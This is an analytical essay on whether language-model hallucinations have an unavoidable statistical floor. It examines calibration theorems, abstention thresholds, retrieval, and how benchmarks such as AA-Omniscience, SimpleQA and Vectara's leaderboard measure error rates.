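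If δ is 20% instead of zero, the right-hand side of the formula is negative, so there is no floor. In this example, any δ above 18.0% has the same effect.

The floor also shrinks when a question has few possible answers. For true-or-false questions, the second term is 2, so Theorem 3 never gives a floor. For multiple-choice questions with four options, the term is 2/3, so there is a floor only if the singleton rate exceeds 67%. Since the formula uses the smallest number of wrong answers, a single true-or-false question in a collection removes the floor for the whole collection. Anyone applying the theorem to a mixed collection would have to treat each kind of question separately.

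Theorem 3 shows that a calibrated model can't learn to abstain at the right moments just from examples of "I don't know" in its training text, however many there are. Suppose that people in the training text answer half of the questions about obscure birthdays and reply "I don't know" to the rest. A calibrated model will also abstain on about half of such questions, but it will invent dates for the other half. It reproduces how often the writers abstained, and their ignorance is unrelated to which facts are missing from its training text.

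These singleton rates are hypothetical, which limits what a defender of current error rates can conclude from them. Kalai and Vempala suppose that half of the posts about people's lunches are unique, and the 20% for birthdays in the later paper is also an assumption. Neither paper measures the rate in a commercial model's training text.

The second is the denominator. Kalai and Vempala extend their bound to several types of fact at once, and the floor for each type is then a share of all the documents the model generates. If 1% of documents mention a birthday and a fifth of those birthdays appear once, birthdays add at most 0.2 percentage points to the floor for all documents. So the floor can be around 20% for questions about birthdays and still be tiny for a chatbot's responses as a whole.

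The bound gives a minimum error rate, and researchers have had less success using it to predict exact rates. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns report that the weights of the monofact rate and miscalibration varied considerably between models and data sets, so they study only the general relationship. By contrast, *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes that researchers can estimate hallucination rates from simple statistics of the training text if the model is calibrated well enough. *Innovation* (2026) derives a related bound from how often a model states things absent from its training text.

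### Errors without a statistical floor

These theorems give no floor for many common types of error, most obviously errors about facts that appear often in the training text, such as Einstein's birthday. If every fact of some type appears at least twice, the singleton rate is zero and so is the floor. Even for a type of fact with a high singleton rate, the calibrated algorithm answers correctly whenever the training text contains the answer, if only once. A base model that gets such a fact wrong has failed to store or retrieve it. This may happen because the model's capacity is limited, as Kalai and Vempala suggest for invented references, but the singleton rate doesn't make it unavoidable.

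Facts that follow from rules don't have this kind of floor either. An inequality such as 17 < 124,398 may never have appeared in writing, but a model that has learned how numbers work can still state it safely. A title for a non-existent book would also be new, but it would be false. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors about arithmetic and other systematic facts, and they note that many people would call these reasoning errors instead of hallucinations. Spelling and grammar also follow learnable patterns, and language models rarely get them wrong.

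A third type is answers that someone can check against a supplied text, such as summaries and translations. If comparing the output with the source can reveal a mistake, that output can be discarded, so Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical argument that such errors must occur. They add that, for GPT-4, OpenAI reported a larger reduction in these errors than in errors about the world at large.

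Some error floors apply only to a particular kind of model. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the previous two. Kalai and colleagues consider how such a model would complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both prompts end in the same two words, so the model can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the prompts are equally common and these are the only two possible completions, its error rate is at least 50%. This floor is proven for models of this type, but it doesn't apply to a model that can take the first word into account.

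Counting letters is a more recent example. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Models like this process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting harder. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spells the word letter by letter and reliably finds the single D. Even a proof that V3's design made its errors unavoidable would therefore not justify the same errors in other models. Kalai and colleagues infer that, if the two models had similar training data, V3's errors came from a poor model for the task.

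Models also make errors by copying falsehoods from their training text. The theorems assume that the text contains none, so they set no floor for these errors. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training has reduced the repetition of common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so some of these errors are avoidable.

### How post-training can remove the floor

The case for a small δ depends on training the model to predict text, as base models are. Post-training often has a different goal. Reinforcement learning makes the model's high-scoring responses more likely. If an invented birthday scores worse than "I don't know", training will shift probability from the 365 dates to "I don't know", even if people hardly ever write that at the same point in real text. The model then predicts real text less well, and δ can grow. Nothing in this process pushes δ back towards zero, because the developer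 is no longer minimising the loss for which δ vanishes.

In the birthday example with 100 million training examples, Theorem 3 requires err + δ to be at least 18.0%. A model with an error rate of 5% must therefore have a δ of at least 13%, and a model that never errs must have one of at least 18%. Kalai and colleagues accept this consequence and write that aligned models, meaning those whose post-training has succeeded, "should be poorly calibrated". Vempala said in his talk that nothing in principle prevents post-training from reducing hallucinations to zero.

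Poor calibration doesn't guarantee a low error rate, though. A model that always gives the same wrong date for Zoe's birthday has a δ of 1 and an error rate of 100%. Post-training can make models overconfident or cautious, and in either case a large δ removes the floor but doesn't necessarily reduce errors.

Anyone who wants to use Theorem 3 to excuse a chatbot's errors would therefore have to measure the chatbot's δ. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple method: sample the training text and the model's output, then compare how many samples in each group the model assigns a probability above the threshold. This requires access to the training text and the model's probabilities, which outsiders seldom have for commercial chatbots. The GPT-4 exam results mentioned earlier don't provide δ.

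## What a system can give up to get below the floor

The statistical floor applies to a calibrated model that answers from its training data alone and abstains about as often as the people who wrote that data. A system that drops any of these conditions can have an error rate below the floor, but it usually gives up something else.

### Miscalibrating a model on purpose

Post-training is one way to give up calibration. Another is to repeat some of the training examples, which Miao and Kearns tried in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They began with bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the item before it. They trained the models on 10,000 facts from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model then generated 10,000 lists. A list that named Christopher Nolan as the director of *Dune: Part Two*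 would be a hallucination, because Denis Villeneuve directed it.

Miao and Kearns raised the monofact rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often facts repeated. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. It could stay below the monofact rate because miscalibration also rose, and the floor is roughly the monofact rate minus miscalibration.

They then kept the monofact rate fixed and gave some training statements extra weight. Doing this for 312 statements, about 6% of the data, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. When they gave nearly every statement the extra weight, the benefit disappeared, because the relative probabilities were almost the same as before the weighting.

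The same method had mixed results on four older language models, which Miao and Kearns trained further on invented biographies. They trained T5-Small normally for the first two-thirds of the time, with a monofact rate of 27.65%, then gave 5% of the biographies ten times the weight, and hallucination fell by about 40%. But in two versions of GPT-2, extra weight at the end of training made hallucination worse, and extra weight at the start reduced it by only 8–10%. Most present chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, so the 40% reduction is a poor estimate of how much the method would help them.

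T5-Small hallucinated less after the change, but it was only about as good at completing a particular person's details as it had been just before. A model that continued with ordinary training kept improving on this test, although it hallucinated more. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often when it writes freely.

Lowering the monofact rate in a sample of fixed size also limits how many different facts the sample can contain. The lowest rate in the biography experiment was 15.5%. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 biographies can contain at most 5,775 different ones, because every biography that doesn't appear exactly once appears at least twice. The model hallucinates less partly because it has fewer people to learn about.

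Miao and Kearns also derive a bound that a developer can calculate without knowing the true distribution of facts. It replaces miscalibration with the square root of half the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in its training sample. If the monofact rate is 30% and the divergence is 0.02, the miscalibration term is √0.01, or 10 percentage points. That leaves a floor of at most 20%, before the allowances for sampling error.

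### Errors without calibration

Giving up calibration helps only if it keeps the model close to what it has learned. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava prove this within Kalai and Vempala's framework. They say a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to a statement that isn't in its training data.

Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of statements missing from the training data. Under the regularity condition, all the missing statements are equally likely to be true. At most K of them are, so each is true with probability at most K/|U|. A model that innovates, calibrated or not, therefore has at least a 1 − K/|U| chance of assigning nonzero probability to a falsehood.

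Das and Srivastava also prove a bound on the rate. With 99% confidence,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − 100 × K/|U|).

With a million truths and a trillion missing statements, the factor in brackets is 0.9999. If 10% of a model's output is then new, at least 9.999% of its output is false. Calibration matters in this framework because it forces the model to generate new statements. Giving up calibration barely lowers the minimum share of false output if the model still generates just as many new statements.

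The result depends mainly on the regularity condition, which is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic. The framework also doesn't account for meaning. Das and Srivastava explain that a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates in the framework's sense if and only if it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. Even "I don't know" would count as a hallucination if the source never contained it, so the theorem can't show that a chatbot must state falsehoods when it is free to abstain.

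The paper's experiment used simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and AI judges decided whether each generated text could be a review, and the share of texts that failed closely tracked the share that were new. The experiment is weaker than the proof because a text that couldn't pass as a review is closer to gibberish than to a plausible falsehood.

*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) also derives errors without assuming calibration. In its setting, a developer sees only true training data and must choose from a fixed set of models. Suppose there are two models, one that generates numbers between 0 and 0.5 and one that generates numbers between 0.5 and 1. In one possible world, every number in the lower half is "true", but in the upper half only the numbers on a long finite list are. In the other world, the halves are swapped. Half of the training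 data comes from each half of the range.

If the finite list is long enough, the training data will probably contain no repeats, and a sample without repeats looks the same in both worlds. So whatever method the developer uses to choose a model, there is a case in which the probability of picking the wrong one is more than one third. That model's output is entirely false, while the other model would have made no errors. Repeated numbers would have revealed which half had the finite list, so the difficulty again comes from facts that appear only once.

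This is a worst case, and it depends on which models the developer can choose from. If one of them always abstained, and abstaining counted as true, the developer could safely pick it. Wu and colleagues themselves point out that a system that only repeats its training data never hallucinates when the data are true.

Wu and colleagues also show how to do better than replaying. If the developer knows in advance that the truth belongs to a limited family of possibilities, a system with enough data can be as informative as its source and still rarely err. The amount of data needed depends on the family's VC dimension, which is the largest number of statements that can be true or false in every combination. Strong rules keep this number small. For the birthdays of a million unrelated people, it is at least a million, because "born on 1 January" could be true of any subset of them. Wu and colleagues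 add that their method is not computationally efficient.

### Breadth

A system that says only what it has seen gives up breadth, the range of true statements it can produce. Breadth is different from coverage, the share of requests it answers. A chatbot that recommends the same five good films to everyone answers every request and says nothing false, but has very little breadth.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study breadth with a game. An opponent picks a set of valid statements from a possibly infinite list of sets and reveals its members one by one. A program has to produce valid statements that haven't come up yet, without being told whether it is right. They prove that some program always stops producing invalid statements after a finite number of steps.

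A simplified version of one of their examples shows what the program has to give up. The valid set is either all whole numbers, including the negative ones, or all whole numbers from some starting point upwards. So far, the opponent has revealed every number from −5 to 20. The program can safely continue with 21, 22 and so on forever, but not with −6, because the valid numbers might start at −5. If it never goes below the lowest number revealed, it never errs, but it always leaves out infinitely many valid numbers if all whole numbers are valid.

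*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that this conflict is common. The paper defines a program as having breadth if it can eventually produce every valid statement it hasn't seen. For most collections of possible truths, no program that writes one word at a time can have breadth and avoid invalid statements. This holds even if the program is allowed to miss a finite number of valid statements, provided that the set of statements it can produce eventually stops changing. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) independently shows the conflict, and constructs a collection for which no program of any design can have breadth and avoid invalid statements.

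These proofs don't establish a minimum error rate, because they define a program as hallucinating if it gives any invalid statement a positive probability, however small. Kalavasis and colleagues list as an open problem how much of the set of valid statements a program must miss if it may hallucinate at a given rate. Later work has made some progress. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes a looser standard from Kleinberg and Wei, which allows a program to miss infinitely many valid statements and measures how densely its output fills the valid set. According to Kalavasis and colleagues, Kleinberg and Wei's algorithm eventually stops hallucinating and still covers a non-trivial fraction of that set.

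The conflict also depends on learning only from valid statements. In the example with whole numbers, a single label marking −6 as invalid would settle the question. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that labelled falsehoods make breadth without error possible for every countable collection, given enough data, and they see this as theoretical support for human feedback in post-training. But such labels are an inefficient way to learn arbitrary facts, since working out one person's birthday by elimination would take 364 of them.

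### Karpowicz's four properties

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for a conflict inside the model, in how it combines things it already knows. He describes the model as an auction in which internal components bid to influence the answer. Ideally, the process would have four properties:

- Truthful reporting: the components report what they know accurately.
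- Semantic information conservation: the answer carries no more confidence than the components' knowledge supports.
- Participation: every component with relevant knowledge contributes.
- Knowledge-constrained optimality: the answer is the best one that the available knowledge allows.

Karpowicz argues that no method of combining the components can have all four properties when the components compete over a fact they all hold. The properties need not conflict when the components don't compete.

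What a model gives up matters a great deal. Karpowicz gives the example of a question about the outcome of talks between two countries. The model has information that the talks took place and that one country wanted a trade agreement, but none about how they ended. It could invent an agreement that cuts tariffs by 15%, or it could describe the talks and state that it has no information about the outcome. Karpowicz objects that users may find the second reply irritating and unsatisfying. That is a real drawback, but the reply contains nothing false, so the example doesn't show that the model has to hallucinate.

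The theorem concerns excess confidence, which isn't the same as error. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, add up the scores that their components give to each possible next word. If two components each give "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%, adding their scores raises "yes" to about 84%. Karpowicz counts this increase as excess confidence. But if the components had independent evidence, and "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand, the combined probability would be exactly right.

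Karpowicz acknowledges that the theorem doesn't prove any output factually wrong. He also notes that the size of the excess depends on how one divides the model into components, even when the model's output stays the same. The theorem describes trade-offs that designers may face, but it can't be used to set a floor for the error rate.

### Coverage and the decision to abstain

Abstaining is the most direct way to avoid a false answer. In a 1970 paper on recognition systems that can reject an input instead of guessing, C. K. Chow worked out the classic rule for when to abstain. The system should answer only if its best answer is likely enough to be right. Kalai and colleagues apply the same idea to language models.

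The threshold follows from what an error costs. Say a correct answer is worth 1, an abstention is worth 0, and an error costs L. If the best answer has a probability p of being right, answering is worth p − (1 − p) × L on average. This is better than abstaining when

p − (1 − p) × L > 0,

which rearranges to

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold t. If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct answer, L is 1 and the system should answer when it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% when L is 3 and 90% when L is 9. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 when L is 3, so the system should give it. When L is 9, the same answer is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the system should abstain.

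To see what this does to the error rate, take a system that faces 100 questions. Its best answer has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, 80% on 20, 60% on another 20, and 10% on the last 20. The system knows these probabilities. On average, it gets the following results:

| Cost of an error (L) | Threshold | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
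| 0 | 0% | 100 | 68 | 32 | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 80 | 66 | 14 | 17.5% |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | 54 | 6 | 10% |
| 9 | 90% | 40 | 38 | 2 | 5% |

The system has the same knowledge in every row, yet its error rate over all 100 questions ranges from 32% to 2%. Raising L from 0 to 1 avoids 18 wrong answers and loses only two right ones. But raising it from 3 to 9 avoids four wrong answers and loses 16 right ones, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than four times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

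A system gives up even less to avoid the errors behind the statistical floor for birthdays. If a birthday is missing from the training data, a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. By Chow's rule, the system should abstain if L, the loss from an error relative to the value of a correct answer, is more than 1/364, or about 0.3%. Abstaining on 365 such questions avoids 364 falsehoods and loses one correct answer, on average. The case for abstaining is much weaker on a true-or-false question the system has no information about, because a guess is right half of the time.

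Abstaining can also do harm, for example when a user has to act immediately. If the penalty for abstaining is A, the threshold falls to (L − A)/(1 + L). With L = 3 and A = 1, the system should answer when it is more than 50% sure, down from 75%.

Chow's rule works only if the system can estimate how likely its answers are to be right. This is a practical obstacle, because the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested were overconfident when L was 3 or 9. Estimating this accurately is also a form of calibration, but it differs from the calibration used in the floor. A chatbot may correctly estimate that its guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and therefore withhold it. Its confidence is then well calibrated, but it produces far fewer birthdays than real text does. This mismatch with real text is the poor calibration that Kalai and colleagues expect of aligned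 models.

### Looking things up

The statistical floor also assumes that the system has only its training data to use. A chatbot with a search engine can find an obituary that its training text never included, put it into the prompt and read the date from it. The fact is then no longer missing when the model answers, so the floor doesn't apply. The relevant rate is now how often a fact is missing from both the model's memory and the search results.

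Search doesn't reduce that share to zero. Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions will remain unanswerable, such as those about unpublished birthdays. The system still has to abstain or guess.

Searching also creates errors that memory alone wouldn't have produced. The page may be wrong, out of date, or about someone else with the same name. The model may also misread a good page, such as by taking the date of a funeral for the date of death. Karpowicz likewise lists search quality and the model's faithfulness to what it finds as remaining weak points.

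An invented example shows how these effects combine. A chatbot receives 1,000 questions about birthdays, and 200 of the dates are missing from its training data. It remembers the other 800 correctly. If it guesses the missing dates, it makes about 200 errors. A search engine then finds a page for 150 of them. If 2% of the pages are wrong and the chatbot misreads another 2%, it makes about six errors on these 150 questions. On the remaining 50, it makes about 50 more errors if it guesses and none if it abstains.

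The result is worse if the chatbot searches for everything and trusts the pages over its own memory. At the same 4% rate, it makes about 32 errors on the 800 questions it would have answered correctly from memory. Search can therefore lower total errors while adding errors on easy questions.

A reader can check for misreading by comparing the answer with the page. Karpowicz proves that, under certain conditions, a program can decide whether an answer goes beyond what the given evidence supports. But the evidence itself may be false, so a chatbot that accurately repeats a wrong date from an obituary would pass this check and still misinform the user.

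### The minimum depends on the job

The floor of about 18% in the earlier birthday example applies to a calibrated model, whose coverage and breadth come from its training text. But someone checking a date for a legal document would probably prefer a system that abstains whenever it has no source, and the 18% floor doesn't apply to that system.

The minimum error rate on a task is undefined until someone specifies how many questions the system must answer, how wide a range of true statements it must be able to produce, and what sources it can consult. If the system may abstain on every question, the minimum is zero. If it must answer every question from memory, including those about unpublished birthdays, the minimum may be high, but then the requirement to answer causes many of the errors. Anyone who calls an observed rate unavoidable has to state these requirements and explain why the system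 should meet them.

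## Error rates measured in current systems

An observed error rate depends on what the tester divides by. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on the other 30. Its 10 errors are 10% of all questions, 14% of the 70 questions it answered, and 25% of the 40 questions it didn't get right.

OpenAI's SimpleQA figures for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini are shares of all the questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, instead reports a "hallucination rate" for its test of factual recall, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. This rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and abstentions, which gives 25% for the model in the example.

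This hallucination rate can go up when a model improves. If the model learned the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, it would have 80 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 abstentions. Its error rate would still be 10%, but its hallucination rate would double to 50%.

A model that knows very little can also have a very low hallucination rate. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the first version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test, at 1%. Going by its name, it has about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), a tiny fraction of what leading models have. It gave wrong answers to at most 1% of the questions, but the hallucination rate doesn't measure how many it answered correctly.

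### Factual questions from memory

The current version of AA-Omniscience, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Artificial Analysis puts each question to a model once, without web search or other tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then grades the response against a reference answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

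The main result is the Net Score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. A wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a correct one raises it, so the threshold in Chow's rule is 50%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest Net Score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. But Fable 5.1 had the most correct answers (68%), and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%), followed by Carbon (11%) and Command A+ (14%).

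We can work out some of the error rates from these figures. Fable 5.1 got 68% right and has a Net Score of 46, so it got 68 − 46 = 22% wrong. For Carbon, let c be the share of correct answers. The share of wrong answers is 11% of the rest, so

c − 0.11 × (1 − c) = 0.54,

which makes c about 59% and the error rate about 5%. The table includes similar calculations for two results on the first version of the test, along with the SimpleQA results from 2025.

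| Model | Test and date | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted answers | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | SimpleQA, 2025 | 24% | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA, 2025 | 22% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | AA-Omniscience v1, earlier in 2026 | 57% | 37% | 39% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience v1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 26% | 73% |
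| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience v1.1, October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 24% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience v1.1, October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 7% | 11% |

The AA-Omniscience error rates come from rounded scores, so they may be off by about a point, or by a few points in the last column. The column for attempted answers also leaves out partial answers.

On the same test in the same month, Fable 5.1 made nearly five times as many errors as Carbon. Per 100 questions, it gave about nine more right answers and about 17 more wrong ones. Fable 5.1 is therefore the better choice only for a user whom a wrong answer harms less than about half as much as a right answer helps.

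For some other models, the published scores only set limits. Argon's error rate can't be more than 4% of all questions, since the questions it didn't get right are only part of the total. Its Net Score was not among the top three, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Opus 5.5, at its highest effort setting, got at most 66% right and had a Net Score of 48, so its error rate was at most about 18%. GPT-6 Astra, which led the first version of the test in September with a Net Score of 44, got at most 65% right, so its error rate was at most about 21%.

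If we treat the 3,000 questions as a random sample, the margin of error on the Net Score is about three points either way for Fable 5.1 and about two for Carbon. The two-point difference between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 could therefore be due to chance, but the eight-point difference between Carbon and Fable 5.1 is very unlikely to be. The Claude scores are labelled "Default Fallback", and an earlier entry for Claude Fable 5 names Opus 4.8 as the fallback, so these scores apparently include some questions handled by a second model.

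SimpleQA also has a revised version, which Google made by removing duplicate questions and wrong reference answers and balancing the topics. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, it has 1,000 questions, of which 18% are about politics and 16% about science and technology. The answer is a date for 22% of the questions, a person for 20% and a number for 19%.

The usual summary score for this test is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions that the model gets right and the share of attempted answers that are right. In the example at the start, these are 60% and 86%, which gives an F1 of 71%. When the revised test came out, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1, at 55.6%. A model could get that score by answering every question and getting 44.4% wrong, or by answering only 38.5% of the questions and getting none wrong. So a reader can't tell from F1 how often a model states something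 false.

Hallucination results in 2025 varied widely by model and by test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience that November, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 28%. The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high, above 84%, although both models were near the top for correct answers. GPT-5 did much better on a Chinese-language test of 37 models, HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales*. Two versions of it ranked first and second for controlling hallucinations, with the Claude 4 Opus series close behind. That test combines factual errors with departures from the context the user supplied.

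### Changes over time

On SimpleQA, a 2024 benchmark, gpt-5-thinking-mini has a much lower error rate than o4-mini because it abstains far more often, not because it answers more questions correctly.

The first version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* shows a different kind of improvement, which came mostly from more correct answers. In an earlier 2026 snapshot, from when GPT-5.5 was new, the best Net Score was 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. By September the best was 44, and the highest share of correct answers had risen from 57%, for GPT-5.5, to 67%, for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's error rate was about 13 points lower than GPT-5.5's, with ten of those points corresponding to more correct answers and only about three to more abstentions or partial answers. The two models come from different companies, so this is a change in the most accurate model available, which is not quite the same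 as progress within one product.

A small part of the rise may come from a change in grading. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade several of its tests and reported that scores rose slightly while rankings stayed largely the same.

The series ends with the first version. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis cut the number of questions from 6,000 to 3,000, dropping those that had become too easy, correcting others and adding new ones. Most models score lower as a result, which the company attributes to the new questions and not to any decline in the models. Fable 5.1's score rose from 43 to 46. Neither the lower scores nor this increase is evidence about whether models became more truthful between September and October.

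### Summaries of a supplied document

A model that summarises a document doesn't need to remember facts, because the document contains them. Kalai and Vempala found no clear statistical argument that summarisation errors must occur. Models still make them, and the measured rate varies a great deal depending on who measures it.

Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, publishes the *Hallucination Leaderboard*, which reports the share of each model's summaries that introduce something the source document doesn't support. A specialised detection model compares each summary with its source. In August 2025 the best models had rates of 0.6% to 0.9%. These scores were too close to separate the leading models, and Vectara has since switched to a harder set of articles, which it keeps private. The new set is more useful for comparing new models, but rates from before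 and after the switch can't be treated as a trend.

Vectara has also tried a different kind of grader, FaithJudge, which is a language model that receives human-labelled examples of hallucinations before it grades a response. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes this method. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching relevant documents and giving them to the model along with the question.) The responses FaithJudge grades include summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data.

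The rates from this grader are far higher. For twelve selected models, the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B. DeepSeek's openly released R1-0528 (9.78%), GPT-4.1 (11.94%), GPT-4o (15.85%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (16.05%) fall between them. The lowest rate is about seven times 0.9%, the top of the August range. The tasks, the grader and the selection of models all differ, and these figures alone don't show how much each contributes to the gap.

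All twelve percentages are consistent with a test of 511 responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 6.26% would then be 32 responses and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 6.65% would be 34, so which of them ranks first depends on two responses. Flash and Qwen2.5-72B differ by 74 responses, which is much too large a gap for chance to explain.

Very low hallucination rates are hard to measure with an automatic detector. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of faithful summaries and catches 80% of unfaithful ones. A model that never hallucinates would get a measured rate of 1%, and a model that hallucinates in 1% of summaries would get about 1.8%. A small change in the detector could shift measured rates by more than the differences among the best models on Vectara's old leaderboard. If a model's measured rate is 0.6%, the detector rarely raises false alarms on its summaries, but that rate doesn't show how many hallucinations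 the detector misses.

### Long answers, conversations and search

The error rate for long answers depends on whether the denominator is answers or claims. Suppose a model writes biographies with 50 factual claims each, and 1% of the claims are false. If the errors are independent, about 40% of the biographies contain at least one. The error rate is then about 40% under the definition Kalai and colleagues use, but 1% per claim. In practice errors probably cluster, since a model that confuses two people will get several things wrong at once, so fewer biographies would contain an error. The same arithmetic applies to a conversation with many replies.

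Most tests of long professional work aren't designed to produce either figure. Artificial Analysis runs one called GDP.pdf, in which models answer 100 tasks from documents totaling 4,592 pages. A grader checks each answer against a list of criteria without seeing the documents, and an answer passes only if it meets all the criteria. An answer can therefore fail for leaving something out even if it contains nothing false, and it can pass with a false statement that none of the criteria cover.

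The rubric for AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks based on business projects that last several weeks, has a similar gap. Its grader is given the submitted work but not the source files. Under its instructions, the grader should not fail a citation just because it can't check it, and should consider whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed". An invented reference in the right format could meet that standard. The rule is reasonable for a grader without the sources, but it means a high pass rate isn't evidence of a low hallucination rate.

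GDPval-AA v2.1 is closer to the way many people now use these systems, because the models can search the web and open pages. It has 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Judges pick the better of two models' work on the same task, and their choices determine the models' ratings under the Elo system, which chess also uses. These ratings are relative, so they could stay the same even if every model made half as many errors.

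The AA-Omniscience figures, including Fable 5.1's 22%, are for questions that models had to answer from memory. Neither these figures nor an Elo rating measures a chatbot's error rate when it can use a search engine.

HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, uses 5,000 conversations about health. The model under test writes the next reply, and a grader scores it against criteria written by doctors. This can measure how well a model responds to the earlier turns, but because the test supplies those turns, it can't measure how often a model's own errors lead to further errors over a long conversation.

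### Law and medicine

AA-Omniscience covers six areas, including health and law, but a model's overall error rate may be a poor guide to its error rate in either. In the benchmark's first version, models from three different laboratories led in the six areas, and Artificial Analysis recommends choosing a model for the intended use rather than for its general performance. If a sixth of the questions were about law, a model with an overall error rate of 5% could have an error rate of 30% in law and zero elsewhere.

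Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 tests legal work beyond factual recall. Its 120 private tasks, drawn from 24 areas of legal practice, require a model to produce finished documents. Unlike the rubrics for GDP.pdf and AA-Briefcase, its grading includes a check of every document against the source material. Three judges grade the work criterion by criterion, and a task scores zero if the document contains any material hallucination.

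That rule makes sense in a profession where one invented case can discredit a whole filing, but it also makes the score impossible to convert into an error rate. If a model scores 40%, material hallucinations could account for all of the failures on the other 60% of tasks or for none of them, since a missing clause or a weak argument can also fail a task. The score only puts an upper limit of 60% on the share of tasks with a material hallucination.

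MLCR-AA, a test based on long and fragmented medical records, works in a similar way. It has 60 questions of the kind that come up when insurers review a claim, and each model answers every question three times. An answer passes if at least two of three judges find it complete and free of claims that contradict the record, so a failure may be an omission or a falsehood. An invented detail, such as an allergy that no doctor ever asked about, might even pass if nothing in the record contradicts it. HealthBench's scores also combine different kinds of failure, because its criteria include things such as whether the reply sends someone to emergency care when it should. A failure of that kind may well matter more to a patient than a wrong date, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model said something false.

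### Difficult questions, leaked answers and automated graders

Tests of factual recall, by design, contain far more hard questions than ordinary use does. If all models always get the same 600 out of 1,000 questions right, those questions don't help to compare the models, so a test designer will remove them. The error rate of a model with 40 errors then rises from 4% to 10% without any change in its behaviour. Artificial Analysis removed questions in this way for version 1.1.

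The way SimpleQA's questions were selected also makes long-term comparisons less reliable. Epoch AI notes that the questions were originally meant to be difficult for GPT-4. Suppose two models each know a random half of all facts, and we keep only the questions that the first model gets wrong. The first model then scores 0% and the second about 50%, although they know equally much. Real selection is less extreme, but it still makes GPT-4 look worse next to later models than a neutral set of questions would. Some of the apparent progress since 2024 may come from this effect.

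Leaked answers lower the measured error rate. SimpleQA Verified is public, so its questions and answers can end up in the training text of newer models, which may then recall the test instead of knowing the subject. Artificial Analysis publishes only some of its questions, and it removed all 600 of the first version's public questions from version 1.1. Across 86 models, average scores on the new public and private questions differ by only 0.2 points. The new public questions had apparently only just come out, so the models had little chance to learn them, and the small difference is weak evidence against leaks. It does show that the two sets are about equally hard, so if models later do much better on the public set, leaked answers will be the likely reason.

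Grading errors matter most for the models that make the fewest mistakes. Suppose a model answers 58 of 100 questions correctly and 4 incorrectly, and the grader wrongly rejects 2% of the correct answers. The measured error rate rises from 4% to about 5.2%, nearly a third higher. For a model with 22 wrong answers, the same kind of grading error would make little difference. AA-Omniscience relies on a single grading model, but the grading is fairly simple because the model has the reference answer. For the more subjective grading in AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies to reduce bias towards a judge's own model family.

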